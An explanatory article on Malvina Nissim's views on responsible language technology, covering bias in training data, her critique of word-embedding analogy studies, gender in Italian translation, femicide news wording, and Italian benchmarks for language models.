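# Malvina Nissim's public views on responsible language technology

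## Who is Malvina Nissim, and whom does she hold responsible for language technology?

Malvina Nissim (born 1975) is an Italian linguist who holds the chair of Computational Linguistics and Society at the University of Groningen, in the Netherlands. Researchers in computational linguistics, or natural language processing (NLP), build and study computer systems that analyse or produce human language, such as translation programs, voice assistants and chatbots. Nissim also gives many public talks. She has spoken to school classes and at a TEDx event, and on International Women's Day 2021 she lectured on gender bias in AI at the invitation of the European Council.

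Nissim came to language technology from linguistics, with a degree from the University of Pisa in 1998 and a doctorate from Pavia in 2002. Her thesis was on determiners (words such as "the" and "her") in phrases that refer back to something already mentioned. According to her CV, she held research posts in Edinburgh and Rome, then a tenured post at the University of Bologna from 2006, and moved to Groningen in 2014.

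Groningen gave her the chair from 1 February 2020. According to the University of Groningen's *Malvina Nissim appointed Professor of Computational Linguistics and Society* (2020), her research pays special attention to the influence of language technology on society, and the post includes developing teaching in the field. On the website of the Humane AI Group RUG, the Groningen research group that she coordinates, she gives five research aims:

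- language technology for everyone
- a larger role for society in the development of language technology
- ethics and literacy in language technology
- a field that grows with and within the humanities
- a better understanding of language through technology

She also sits on the ethics committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's international scholarly society. The ACL adopted a code of ethics in 2020, and its conferences now run ethics reviews of submitted papers. In Italy, she is on the board of the national association for computational linguistics, AILC. She also continues her technical work. *The Mid-life of a Computational Linguist* (2026), the University of Edinburgh's notice of a talk she gave at the start of a two-month research stay, lists language games as tests for language models, methods that improve a model's reasoning during use, and personalised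 dialogue and translation.

### How a language model learns

Nissim's view of responsibility depends on the fact that modern language systems produce sentences from patterns they find in examples, rather than from rules someone has written down. A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. *Sono solo parole* (Caselli, Lieto and colleagues, 2023), an Italian introduction to ChatGPT whose co-authors include Nissim and Viviana Patti, explains the procedure. The program guesses the next word in a stretch of text and compares its guess with the real one. Each error leads to a small correction of the model's internal numbers, called parameters. The model behind the first ChatGPT had 175 billion of them. After enough corrections, the parameters hold a good deal of grammar, many facts,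 and social attitudes that people express in the texts.

The texts are the training data. *An evening with ChatGPT*, a set of slides by Abur, Al-Khatib and colleagues in a Groningen group that includes Nissim, puts ChatGPT's training data at about 200 billion words, with 92.5% of the data in English and 0.35% in Dutch. By 2025, Nissim was referring to trillions of words.

Prediction is only the first stage of making a chatbot. According to Caselli and colleagues, OpenAI then trained the model on sample conversations written by people. Human judges ranked alternative answers from best to worst, and OpenAI trained the model further to favour the kinds of answers they preferred. Both later stages matter for responsibility because a company hires these people and decides what they should reward.

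In language technology, a system is biased if it systematically reproduces stereotypes or treats groups of people differently. Caselli and colleagues trace much of this bias to the training data. They say the biases in ChatGPT are not very different from those in the texts it was trained on, which come from the societies that express themselves online. They add that a probabilistic model may accentuate these biases. In a made-up example, 70 of every 100 training sentences about an unnamed professor use a masculine form. A program that always picks the most likely form would then write "he" every time.

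Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, to test whether a new model improves on the last one. In *AI and freedom of speech* (2025), a University of Groningen essay for World Press Freedom Day, Nissim mentions tests of logical and mathematical reasoning and of language skills. She warns that a model that is "better" by these measures is not the preferred choice for every task, because it can be more correct but also duller. She asks both developers and users what counts as better.

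### "Language Technology is Everyone's Business"

Nissim gave her inaugural lecture as a professor on 2 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The University of Groningen's announcement, *Inaugural lecture Prof M. (Malvina) Nissim* (2022), listed the lecture's title as "Language Technology is Everyone's Business" and mentioned her concern that users seldom consider their own active role in developing the technology. She explained that concern in an interview with Marjolein te Winkel, which the university published on 21 November. The views described below are those she gave in that interview.

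Developers build these programs by showing a computer many examples, which come from what "you and I leave behind on websites and in documents", as Nissim told te Winkel (2022) in *How human prejudices sneak their way into computer programmes*. If people write more about male professors than female ones, a translation program will tend to translate a professor of unspecified gender as a man. Simply blaming the technology would be short-sighted, because the programs pick up prejudices that people have already expressed, usually without being able to add nuance.

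In Nissim's view, reducing prejudice in a program is possible but hard, and has to be done during development. The work includes "deciding what is a prejudice and what is not", which may be the harder part. More men than women hold professorships, so a program that prefers the masculine form reflects a real proportion. To call the result a prejudice, someone must judge that the proportion is the wrong guide when a sentence leaves the person's gender open, and counting words cannot settle that. Nissim called gender a fairly clear case, at least in simplified binary form, and said that subtler prejudices are much harder to combat. She did not tell te Winkel who should decide what counts as prejudice in those cases, or by what standard.

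Nissim asked users to realise that the programs are not objective and that not everything online is true, and to stay critical about how they apply what the technology makes possible. She did not want people to be afraid of it. Her students, who will build the next applications, get a series of lectures on ethics for the same reason.

"Everyone" covers people in different positions. Anybody who writes online supplies material, mostly without knowing it. Developers can change what the program does with that material, while users can only decide how far to trust the result. Nissim asks different things of each group, and her claim is most convincing as a claim about causes, since a program that learns from human text will pick up human prejudice even if its makers have none.

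It is weaker as an account of who is responsible for the outcome, and two of the difficulties come from her own side. She told te Winkel that the data do not represent society, because not everyone is active online and some languages and ethnic groups appear far less than others. A speaker of a rarely used language has contributed almost nothing to a system's faults but may suffer most from them. The second difficulty is the later training that Caselli and colleagues describe. Nissim said of the programs in November 2022, "All they are doing is adopting the prejudices". For a chatbot whose answers paid workers have corrected and ranked, this is true of the first stage of training but only partly true of the finished product.

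### Awareness without paralysis

In November 2024, at the conference of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence in Bolzano, an interviewer asked Nissim how to balance rapid progress with responsibility to society. Her reply, in *Keeping up with AI*, published by unibz, the university that hosted the conference, began "I don't have a clear answer to this". She said researchers should be aware of the ethical consequences "without being frozen in our research by ethical issues".

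As a middle course, she said researchers should concentrate on putting the models into everyday tools that are not dangerous. But she added that what is dangerous and what is ethical "can be very subjective", and that the research community still has much work to do on this question. The only duty she stated without reservation was that researchers need to make as many people as possible aware of how these systems work, since people who know what the systems are can better avoid putting themselves in danger.

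This is candid but offers little guidance. It rules out indifference and giving up, but leaves nearly every real decision open. A researcher with a dataset of doubtful origin, or a model that others could easily misuse, would not learn from it when to stop. The ACL's code and ethics reviews fill part of the gap by requiring authors to defend particular choices to colleagues. They apply to people who submit papers to the ACL's conferences, but not to a company that releases a product without submitting a paper.

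### What about the companies?

The most serious objection to the idea of shared responsibility is that the people with the most control may end up answering for less than they should. The person who wrote a forum post in 2012 did not choose to train a language model on it. A company selected the data, decided how much to spend on filtering, set the release date and took the revenue. If everyone is responsible, that company can blame everyone else. Te Winkel's interview does little to prevent such a reading. It presents Google Translate and Siri as useful tools with flaws, and doesn't describe any company as having obligations.

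Other researchers in the field assign responsibility differently. Loria, a French computing laboratory, profiled an NLP researcher whom Nissim's students once interviewed in *Karën Fort on ethics in natural language processing* (2024). The profile links the biases of machine learning to the responsibility of developers, most of whom share the same socio-economic background. It also says that machine learning has an inherent tendency towards caricature. If that is right, programs do more than passively repeat what society has written, and somebody is responsible for the exaggeration.

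Emily Bender (2024), a linguist at the University of Washington, points in lecture slides to people who use language technology "not by choice". A job applicant may have to do a screening interview with a virtual agent, and a caller may have to get past one to reach the emergency services. If the system handles the caller's dialect or stutter badly, a critical attitude is no protection, because the caller has no alternative. Nissim's advice to users is much more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a translation than to someone who has to use a system imposed by an employer or a public service.

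A public appeal in Italy raised the same worry about duties without control. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, several hundred scientists signed the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, an open letter asking for binding rules on generative models. They argued that without such rules, small European firms that build products on these models would bear the whole burden of complying with the law while having no control over the models. Regulation, they said, would also place responsibility on those who produce the models and put them on the market. They considered voluntary codes of conduct insufficient, since nobody can enforce them. AILC signed as an organisation while Nissim was on its board, but this does not establish her own opinion.

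Of the texts Nissim has put her name to, the 2023 essay with Caselli, Lieto and Patti comes closest to a reply, and it is much more critical of companies than the 2022 interview. The four recall that in February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of an earlier model, GPT-2, for fear of misuse. In late November 2022 the company opened ChatGPT to the general public, "apparently" having overcome its earlier worries. They object that no complete documentation of ChatGPT's training data exists, and contrast this with BLOOM, a model whose developers made openness about data a founding principle. They credit OpenAI with trying to keep toxic material out, but judge the effects largely superficial because users can easily get round the filters. They also cite investigations into workers who earned less than two dollars an hour for removing that material by hand.

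All of these complaints are about decisions that a company could have made differently. The four also ask who should be held responsible if someone uses such a model to spread disinformation on a large scale, but they leave the question open. They do call for control and intervention by national and supranational institutions, in order to keep public, open research on language technology possible. An open public model would loosen the companies' hold on the field, but it would not make them liable for harm caused by their own models.

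In *Practising responsibility*, a later paper about their university ethics course, Nissim, Patti and Savoldi (2026) tie personal responsibility to the choices practitioners make about methods, models and data, and ask them to consider misuse by third parties as well. They also argue that training data are made rather than simply found, through many unstated choices in selecting, filtering and converting text, and that the people who produce and process the language often disappear from view.

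That partly answers the objection, since it treats the data as something developers make and must answer for. But the responsible party in the paper is the individual practitioner, often a future employee, who may have little say over what an employer releases or when. One of Nissim's research aims is to give society a larger role in developing language technology. This suggests a more favourable reading of "everyone's business", in which the public is owed a say in the decisions as well as a share of the blame. That would require somebody who could make companies listen, and apart from the 2023 call for public institutions to intervene, she has said little about who that should be.

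## Why did she object to the best-known examples of bias in word embeddings?

Nissim has been vague about who should hold companies to account, but she has said specifically that researchers who report prejudice in a system should make sure it does not come from their own test. She and two colleagues, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot, criticized classic examples in her field on these grounds. The most famous is "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker".

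In *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019), Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot pointed out that the software behind these examples could not have given the unbiased answer. In the revised version, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2020, they went further and argued that analogies are not an accurate tool for detecting bias.

### How a program completes an analogy

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Software computes the lists from a large collection of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Most of this dispute concerns one set of embeddings, made from Google News articles, which has 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases.

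Each list can be pictured as an arrow. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues proposed testing embeddings with analogy queries of the form "A is to B as C is to what?". The program goes through the vocabulary and returns the word d with the highest value of

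cos(d, c) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, b)

A good answer is therefore similar to C and B, and not too similar to A. For "man is to king as woman is to what?", the Google News embeddings give "queen", a result that made the method famous.

The usual software also excludes A, B and C from the possible answers, though the formula doesn't show this. The exclusion does no harm in Mikolov's test, where the right answer is always a fourth word. But for the question "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", it rules out "doctor", which is arguably the answer an unprejudiced system should give.

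An invented embedding with three numbers per word shows the effect:

- man: (0.995, 0.1, 0)
- woman: (0.995, −0.1, 0)
- doctor: (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- nurse: (0.48, −0.6, 0.64)

These arrows all have length 1, so the cosine of two words is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. "Doctor" scores 0.597 − 0.597 + 1 = 1.00, and "nurse" scores 0.538 − 0.418 + 0.80 = 0.92. "Doctor" scores higher, but the rule removes it, so the program prints "nurse".

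In this embedding, "doctor" is exactly as close to "man" as to "woman", but the sexist analogy still appears. "Nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man", so the embedding does contain a stereotype, but that difference adds only 0.12 to the score for "nurse". The other 0.80 comes from its similarity to "doctor".

### The paper that made the example famous

The homemaker analogy comes from the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), a paper by five researchers at Boston University and Microsoft. They wanted to show that embeddings absorb gender stereotypes and to find a way to remove those stereotypes. The paper became one of the ten most cited from its conference.

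For most of their examples, they gave the program only the pair "she" and "he" and had it search for other pairs of words that differ in the same direction, rather than using the standard formula. To keep the pairs meaningful, they required the distance between the two words to be at most 1, which corresponds to a cosine of at least 0.5. They also limited the search to the 50,000 most frequent words, excluding those with capitals, digits or punctuation.

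A blog post by one of the five, Social Media Collective's *amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016), describes a mixed output, ranging from brother and sister to surgeon and nurse, with oddities such as "he is to kidney stone as she is to pregnancy". Ten American crowd workers judged each of 150 pairs. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, and at least five rated 72 as gender-appropriate. So the notorious examples came from a minority of the output, as Bolukbasi and colleagues openly reported.

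### What happens without the rule

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot changed the software so that it could return any word, including the three in the query. They first ran Mikolov's test, which includes questions on capitals, plurals and verb forms. With the standard formula, accuracy averaged over the categories fell from 0.71 to 0.21, they reported in the journal version. In the preprint, which gives a figure for each category, accuracy on plurals fell from 86% to under 5%. In most cases the program repeated the second word of the query, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". Nissim and her colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that Tal Linzen and Natalie Schluter had already seen similar drops.

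Then they ran the famous queries on the Google News embeddings, with the standard formula and with the one from the 2016 paper.

| Query | Standard formula, query words barred | Standard formula, any word allowed | Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula, usual restrictions | Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula, restrictions lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
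| he is to doctor as she is to | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

The homemaker analogy appears only with the standard formula and the rule. Bolukbasi's own formula could not have produced it under the paper's settings, because the search covered only the 50,000 most frequent terms and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th. The same limit excluded "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th.

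Small changes in wording also affect the result. Without the rule, "homemaker" ranks second for "computer programmer", but Nissim and colleagues found that it drops to 165th for "programmer" and 13,374th for "coder". A general prejudice about women and programming should not depend so heavily on which near-synonym the researcher uses.

The threshold and the size of the vocabulary also change the answer. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", Bolukbasi's formula gives "midwife" at the original settings. A threshold of 0.9 gives "nurse" and one of 0.8 gives "doctors". With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the answer is "gynecologist" at every threshold tested from 0.8 to 1.2. Nobody can say which setting is right, since there is no list of correct answers to tune against.

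Nissim and her colleagues also made an error in an early version of their preprint. They wrote that the threshold excludes words too close to the query word and hides harmless answers. The formula actually excludes words too far from the query word, as they correctly explain in the journal version.

### The reversed query

Their sharpest criticism concerns a paper that extended the 2016 work to race and religion. For *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) trained embeddings on about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users. The paper's first version reported the analogy in its title as evidence of prejudice against Black people. But the team had accidentally swapped two terms in the query and had actually found the opposite, "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". Nissim and her colleagues confirmed the mistake with the team.

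Manzini's team corrected the error in a second version and changed the list of analogies again in a third. The third version has the same title, but its examples no longer include the title's analogy.

The query was wrong by accident, yet its results still looked like proof. Nissim and colleagues attribute this to selection, because someone who reads down a list of answers looking for prejudice will probably find some. In the second version, three of the six reported answers were ranked between second and tenth by the program. In the third, one example was "christian is to familial as muslim is to warzone". With the standard formula and no rule against query words, "warzone" ranked about 7,172nd on average across the team's five sets of embeddings. The top five answers were familial, domestic, marital, bilateral and mutual.

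That figure may differ from the ranking Manzini and colleagues saw, because they say they used the analogy task from the 2016 paper and kept only analogies that appeared in all five sets, as a safeguard against chance. But Nissim's team tried three formulas and could not reasonably reproduce more than two of the six examples with any of them, even by looking through the top ten. The examples also served mainly as illustration. Manzini and colleagues assessed their method for reducing bias with a separate measure, so that assessment does not depend on "warzone".

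The examples spread beyond one paper when the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed analogies from it in his opening speech at the society's 2019 conference. Nissim and her colleagues worry most about such repetition, because readers of popular articles cannot check the examples and researchers may end up looking for bias in the wrong place. They propose that anyone who reports the answer ranked tenth should also print the nine ranked above it.

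In the journal version, Nissim and her co-authors thank Thomas Manzini and two of the 2016 authors, Kai-Wei Chang and Adam Kalai, for exchanging ideas. None of the three seems to have published a reply.

### An earlier argument for showing everything

Nissim had asked for this kind of openness before, in an article about shared tasks. These are competitions in which research teams build systems for the same problem and organisers rank them on shared test data. Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues had raised ethical concerns about them, including secrecy and unequal resources, in *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks* (2017). Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues replied in *Sharing Is Caring* (2017) that shared tasks are meant to advance research, and that this should come before fair competition.

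The seven Groningen authors, including van der Goot, proposed a main track in which teams may use any data or software, provided they share it with everyone afterwards. A secondary track would be for companies that want to keep theirs private. They also wanted organisers to ask explicitly for negative results, and reviewers to reject vague reports. They warned that teams may tune a system to a dataset and scoring method without solving the underlying problem. This concern is close to Nissim's question in 2025 about what makes a model "better".

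They were more relaxed about conflicts of interest. In their survey of about 100 tasks, organisers who entered their own competition finished near the top, averaging 0.08 on a scale where 0 is first and 1 is last. They attributed this partly to the small number of entrants, although the scale already adjusts for that, and considered disclosure sufficient. That is generous, because organisers see the data before anyone else.

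### Does "doctor" mean that the embedding is fair?

The subtitle "Man is to Doctor as Woman is to Doctor" could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the embedding treats women fairly. The "doctor" result doesn't prove this. Without the rule against returning input words, the same formula also produces "man is to king as woman is to king", even though the embedding does contain information about queens.

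A query word B has a similarity of 1 to itself, so another word can beat it only if its advantage in leaning towards "woman" is greater than its shortfall in similarity. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) gives the similarity of "homemaker" to "computer programmer" as 0.50, so "homemaker" would need a gender advantage of more than 0.50. Across some 48,000 common words and ten gender pairs, these leans had a standard deviation of only 0.053. A heavily biased embedding could therefore still return "computer programmer". So the query, which is useless as a test of fairness with the rule, is nearly useless without it too.

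Nissim and colleagues draw much the same conclusion in the journal version. They say a researcher has to know what the unbiased answer would be before charging a system with bias. "He is to actor as she is to what?" has an obvious one, "actress", because the question is about grammar. It is hard to imagine an unbiased answer to "jew is to greedy as muslim is to what?", another of Manzini's queries, since the question already contains the slur. And nobody should ask a question whose right answer is "doctor" if the software cannot return that word.

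The table shows one stereotyped result that remains after the restrictions are removed. Bolukbasi's formula still gives "nurse" for "he is to doctor as she is to what?" The rule against returning query words makes little difference to this formula, because it scores the query word at zero anyway. So barring "doctor" as an answer explains the standard formula's results much better than it explains all the stereotyped pairs in the 2016 paper.

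### The bias is real, but hard to measure

Nissim and her co-authors state in both versions that embeddings do encode human biases. They object that researchers exaggerate something that is already "biased enough". In an example from the preprint, when any word is allowed, "doctor" heads the list for both women and men. The rest of the lists differ without anyone having to pick out a shocking word: the women's list has gynecologist, nurse, pediatrician and midwife, while the men's has surgeon, cardiologist, neurologist and neurosurgeon.

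Work that doesn't use analogy queries provides better evidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far the name of each occupation leaned towards "she" or "he" in word embeddings, and compared this with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupation is. The two were moderately correlated (0.51). These measurements also correlated strongly (0.81) with those from embeddings trained by a different method on different text.

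The most persuasive study, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), tested whether methods for removing gender bias work. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender lean and applied the 2016 paper's removal method, which makes neutral words equally close to "he" and "she". A program then sorted the words into two groups by similarity alone. The groups still matched the original male and female leans 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the removal. For example, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

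This matters more in practice than any analogy. A program that sorts job applications could learn to give higher scores to words typical of men's CVs, even if "he" and "she" never appear. Gonen and Goldberg call the analogies "party tricks" for this reason, and Nissim's paper repeats their phrase. Their result also undercuts the claim in the 2016 blog post that gender associations could be removed "with a touch of a button".

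But abandoning analogies does not solve the problem of measurement. Zhang and colleagues tested four other measures of gender bias on 320 occupations, using ten pairs of words to define gender, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man". If a measure picks up a real prejudice about surgeons, it should not matter much which pair the researcher chooses. With three of the measures, only about a quarter of the occupations kept the same direction of bias for all ten pairs. With the fourth, which Gonen and Goldberg had proposed, fewer than 15% did. One measure classified "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female, and another classified "bull" as female.

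The test was a somewhat harsh one because it used one word pair at a time, and averaging over many words may remove some of the noise. "She" and "he" also gave more consistent results than most pairs, which is reassuring for the 2016 occupation results. Still, the Sheffield team's explanation of the homemaker analogy goes deeper than Nissim's. "Man" and "woman" have very similar embeddings, so subtracting one and adding the other changes little, and the formula returns a near neighbour of the remaining word. For example, it completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples". On this account, the formula returned "homemaker" because its embedding happens to resemble that of "computer programmer", perhaps through noise, since both terms are uncommon.

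Analogy queries suit older embeddings, which have one fixed list of numbers per word. Newer models compute a different list for each context, and Nissim and her colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers seldom test those with analogies. But the mistake they found could easily recur in another form. If a researcher asks a chatbot whether the doctor in an ambiguous sentence is the man or the woman, and accepts only those two answers, the chatbot can't give the unbiased reply, which is that the doctor could be either.

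## Which people and languages does she say language technology serves badly?

Italian grammar often forces a choice between masculine and feminine, even when no researcher has restricted the answers. The English sentence "I am a professor" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but standard Italian has *un professore* for a man and *una professoressa* for a woman. Nissim told te Winkel in 2022 that Google Translate gives the masculine unless she specifies that she is a female professor. The program has to print one, and its training data are skewed towards the masculine.

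Her other example concerns images rather than grammar. She asked Crayon AI, which draws pictures from a description, for "a professor of computational linguistics with long, brown, curly hair", meaning herself. All nine pictures showed white men with long, brown, curly hair and glasses.

This is harder to excuse than the translation, since nine pictures could easily include both men and women. If the program drew a man 70% of the time, all nine pictures would show men in only about 4% of attempts (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). One set of pictures proves little, but it suggests that the program exaggerated the male majority. That seems to conflict with her remark that programs only adopt existing prejudices.

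The men in the pictures were also all white. Nissim considers other prejudices harder to combat than gender bias, but she didn't describe how programs treat under-represented ethnic groups worse.

### Does the fault persist?

Some recent evidence comes from CALAMITA, a collection of 22 challenges for language models in Italian. More than 80 people contributed to it, and Nissim, Croce and colleagues, in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2026), report how four models did:

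- Llama 3.1 70B, a multilingual model from Meta with 70 billion parameters
- Llama 3.1 8B, its smaller sibling
- ANITA, which shares its base model with the smaller Llama but learned to follow instructions from examples machine-translated into Italian
- Minerva, a model of 7 billion parameters whose developers trained it from scratch on equal parts Italian and English

In one translation test, the English text mentioned "the new Minister of Labour", Nunzia Catalfo, who is a woman. Minerva and the smaller Llama both wrote *il nuovo Ministro*, in the masculine. ANITA put a feminine article and adjective before a masculine noun, *la nuova Ministro*. Only the large Llama used the feminine for all three words, *la nuova Ministra*.

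A more capable model can correct this mistake because it may have learned Catalfo's gender. But no amount of knowledge can determine the speaker's gender from "I am a professor", so a program has to ask, offer both forms, or find wording that avoids gender.

Another CALAMITA challenge tests whether models can translate without gendered wording, and the organisers read 50 of the large Llama's translations from each of two test sets. In sentences from the European Parliament, 6% of the translations were gender-inclusive and 82% were fully gendered. The other set called for experimental endings, such as "@" in place of the masculine -o or feminine -a. In that set, 46% of the translations were fully inclusive, but 40% of the new endings appeared on words that didn't need them.

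Prejudice against women can also be hard to recognise. The Italian word *acida* ("sour") is an insult when it describes a woman but harmless in a recipe. In a test of misogyny detection, the large Llama model produced 581 false positives, including one for a text about a fried dessert with slightly sour cream.

All four models were available by the end of 2024. The results show that the fault persisted after Nissim's 2022 interview, but not how common it is in the strongest models of late 2026.

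### Predicting a writer's gender

In some of her own research, Nissim tried to predict writers' gender from their texts. This is a form of author profiling, which predicts traits such as gender or age. A program typically learns from texts by people whose gender is known, finds features that are more common in one group, and uses them to classify new writers.

Nissim discussed this work in a May 2017 TEDx talk, "Serendipity Beyond Stereotypes". She sums up her argument on her website, writing that humans and machines complement each other in finding telling clues, and that machines can surprise us and make us think in a way "less bound to stereotypes".

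This is plausible. People trying to tell women's writing from men's will probably look for the topics they expect from each. A program that counts every word may show that those topics say very little about the writer's gender, and that an ordinary punctuation habit predicts it better.

But the program still judges individuals by group averages, which is much of what people object to in stereotypes. If the data have only two labels, the program must also assign every writer to one of them, much as the analogy software had to give an answer other than "doctor".

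In the professor example, a translation program could guess the speaker's gender from their other sentences and choose *professoressa* when the guess is "woman". This might be right more often than always picking the masculine, but it would still fail women who write more like the average man, and people who are neither men nor women.

In a 2022 interview, Nissim described the binary treatment of gender as "simplified". She didn't mention author profiling, so it is unclear whether she had changed her mind about the earlier work. Her two positions are reasonably compatible if the purpose of profiling is to study how groups of people write, but not if it is to label individuals.

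### How newspapers write about women killed by men

A study of Italian news is a better application of the TEDx talk's argument that machines can help people see past their own habits of thought. In *Dead or Murdered?* (2022), Minnema, Gemelli, Chiara Zanchi, Tommaso Caselli and Nissim examined how the wording of a report affects whom readers see as responsible for a killing. They cite a 2018 survey in which 56.8% of Italian boys and 38.8% of girls said that a woman is at least partly responsible for violence she has suffered.

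Their sentences came from 2,734 news articles collected for the Italian broadcaster RAI. The paper reports that the articles cover 937 killings in three years. This is probably a mistake, because the paper also gives Italy's rate as 0.4 per 100,000 women in 2017, or roughly 120 killings a year. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (2023), a follow-up using the same collection, counts 582 killings over six years.

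The team used a program to find sentences that presented the event as a killing, a death, a state of being dead, a mere event or a catastrophe. They then sampled equal numbers of each combination of meaning and grammatical construction. They recruited students at several Italian universities, paid them five euros each, and asked them to rate 50 sentences on a scale from 0 to 5. Because the task was tiring and distressing, each student answered only one of three questions:

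- **Focus:** whom or what does the sentence put most attention on?
- **Cause:** does it describe the death as caused by a human being, an object, an emotion or nothing?
- **Blame:** whom or what does it accuse?

The final data cover 400 sentences and 240 participants, whose average age was 23. The table gives the average focus scores for four kinds of wording.

| Wording | Focus on the murderer | Focus on the victim |
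|---|---|---|
| "He killed her" | 3.90 | 2.66 |
| "She was killed" | 1.95 | 3.43 |
| "She died" | 1.87 | 3.92 |
| "The tragedy" | 1.32 | 2.71 |

Changing from active to passive halves the attention on the murderer, even though both sentences describe a killing. The evidence on blame is less direct, because the paper breaks down only the focus scores by grammatical construction. But when the team trained programs to predict the blame scores, words such as *uccide* ("kills") and *assassino* ("murderer") raised the predicted blame on the murderer, while *morta* ("dead") and *accaduto* ("happened") lowered it.

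The students judged what each sentence conveyed, not how guilty they themselves thought the man was. The study therefore shows that readers notice the difference in wording, but not that it changes their opinion of the crime. Real news sentences differ in content as well as grammar. The team cites an earlier survey by Meluzzi and colleagues that used specially written reports and also found that wording affected perceived responsibility.

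The best programs were versions of BERT, a type of language model often used to classify text, trained only on Italian. They explained about 45% of the variation in the students' scores. For blame on the murderer, the best figure was 61%, while just counting words reached 49%. For blame on the victim, the best figure was only 24%, though a careful editor would most want to catch sentences that subtly blame the dead woman. This score was hard to predict because the students seldom saw any blame on the victim and gave it an average of 0.49 out of 5.

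Minnema and colleagues propose support tools that show media professionals how readers may perceive a sentence. They advise against using the models on reports about other kinds of victims, and say that their findings apply to young Italian adults at university. I think an editor should not feel reassured when a tool this weak on victim blame finds nothing.

The follow-up assembled 2,571 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair were about the same case, but one put below-average blame on the perpetrator and the other above-average blame. Such pairs could help train a program to suggest rewrites. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) is about a project in which participants label news about killings of women. In line with the 2022 results, its list of good practices includes active sentences that emphasise the perpetrator's responsibility, such as "he killed his wife".

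### Turning an English model into an Italian or Dutch one

The Italian-only BERT models did better on the news sentences than the multilingual ones, which explained at most 38% of the variation. But a good model for one language is expensive, and few languages have as much text or funding as English.

In *As Good as New*, de Vries and Nissim (2020) tried to avoid much of that expense by reusing OpenAI's English model GPT-2. GPT-2 has a table with an embedding for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. The layers above the table, called Transformer layers, combine the embeddings to predict the next token. De Vries and Nissim expected much of what these layers had learned from English to be useful for related languages too.

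They proceeded in five steps:

1. They made a new vocabulary of tokens for the target language. For Italian, they took it from an existing model.
2. They replaced the English table in the smallest GPT-2 with random numbers, one list per new token.
3. They trained only the table, on about 14 gigabytes of Italian text or 13 of Dutch, and left the Transformer layers unchanged. The new words had to take on values that the English layers could use.
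4. To move to a larger GPT-2, they used the roughly 50,000 English tokens that both sizes share. They fitted a formula that converts a token's 768 numbers in the small model into its 1,024 numbers in the larger one, applied it to the Italian and Dutch tokens, and trained the resulting table further.
5. In the small model, they finally allowed all the layers to change, but only slightly, so that the model could learn the grammar of its new language without losing what it knew.

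After the third step, the Italian or Dutch token closest to an English one was often its translation. De Vries and Nissim checked 200 random pairs by hand and judged 85% of the Italian pairs and 89% of the Dutch pairs correct.

They measured prediction by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that follow. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. The small Italian model reached 42 and the Dutch one 40. When they trained all the layers from the start for the same amount of time, perplexity was 193 for Italian and 219 for Dutch.

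The models did less well when people judged them. De Vries and Nissim showed single sentences to 24 Italian and 15 Dutch speakers, who marked on a bar between "no" and "yes" whether a human could have written each one. The Dutch participants rated every model clearly below human text. For Italian, the small model with all five steps except the enlargement was the only one whose scores did not differ significantly from those of human sentences. Its scores also did not differ significantly from those of GePpeTto, an Italian GPT-2 trained from scratch, even though GePpeTto was much worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 107.

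Before the final step, the Italian model wrongly produced *La prima parte del film venne distribuito*, "The first part of the film was distributed", with a masculine participle where the feminine *parte* requires *distribuita*. English participles don't change with gender, so training on English had not required the unchanged layers to learn this agreement. The Dutch model sometimes wrongly used English word order.

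### Tests written in Italian

GPT-2 is now outdated, and Nissim's group has since put much of its effort into testing what newer models can do in Italian. In the CALAMITA paper, Nissim and colleagues argue that tests translated from English don't capture the real difficulties of a language, so CALAMITA's own tests had to use material originally written in Italian.

Mult-IT (2024), by Rinaldi, Gili and four others, including Nissim, contains over 110,000 multiple-choice questions from practice material for Italian university entrance exams and public-sector jobs. The paper warns that translated questions may sound unnatural and reflect an Anglo-centric choice of topics and views.

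On the largest part of Mult-IT, the big Llama answered 81% of the questions correctly and the small one 66%. ANITA and Minerva, the two models made specially for Italian, scored 63% and 50%, both lower than the general model of similar size. On 5,644 questions, they gave the same answer as each other but a different one from both Llamas, and only 824 of those shared answers were right. These figures give little evidence that the Italian models have Italian knowledge that the general models lack.

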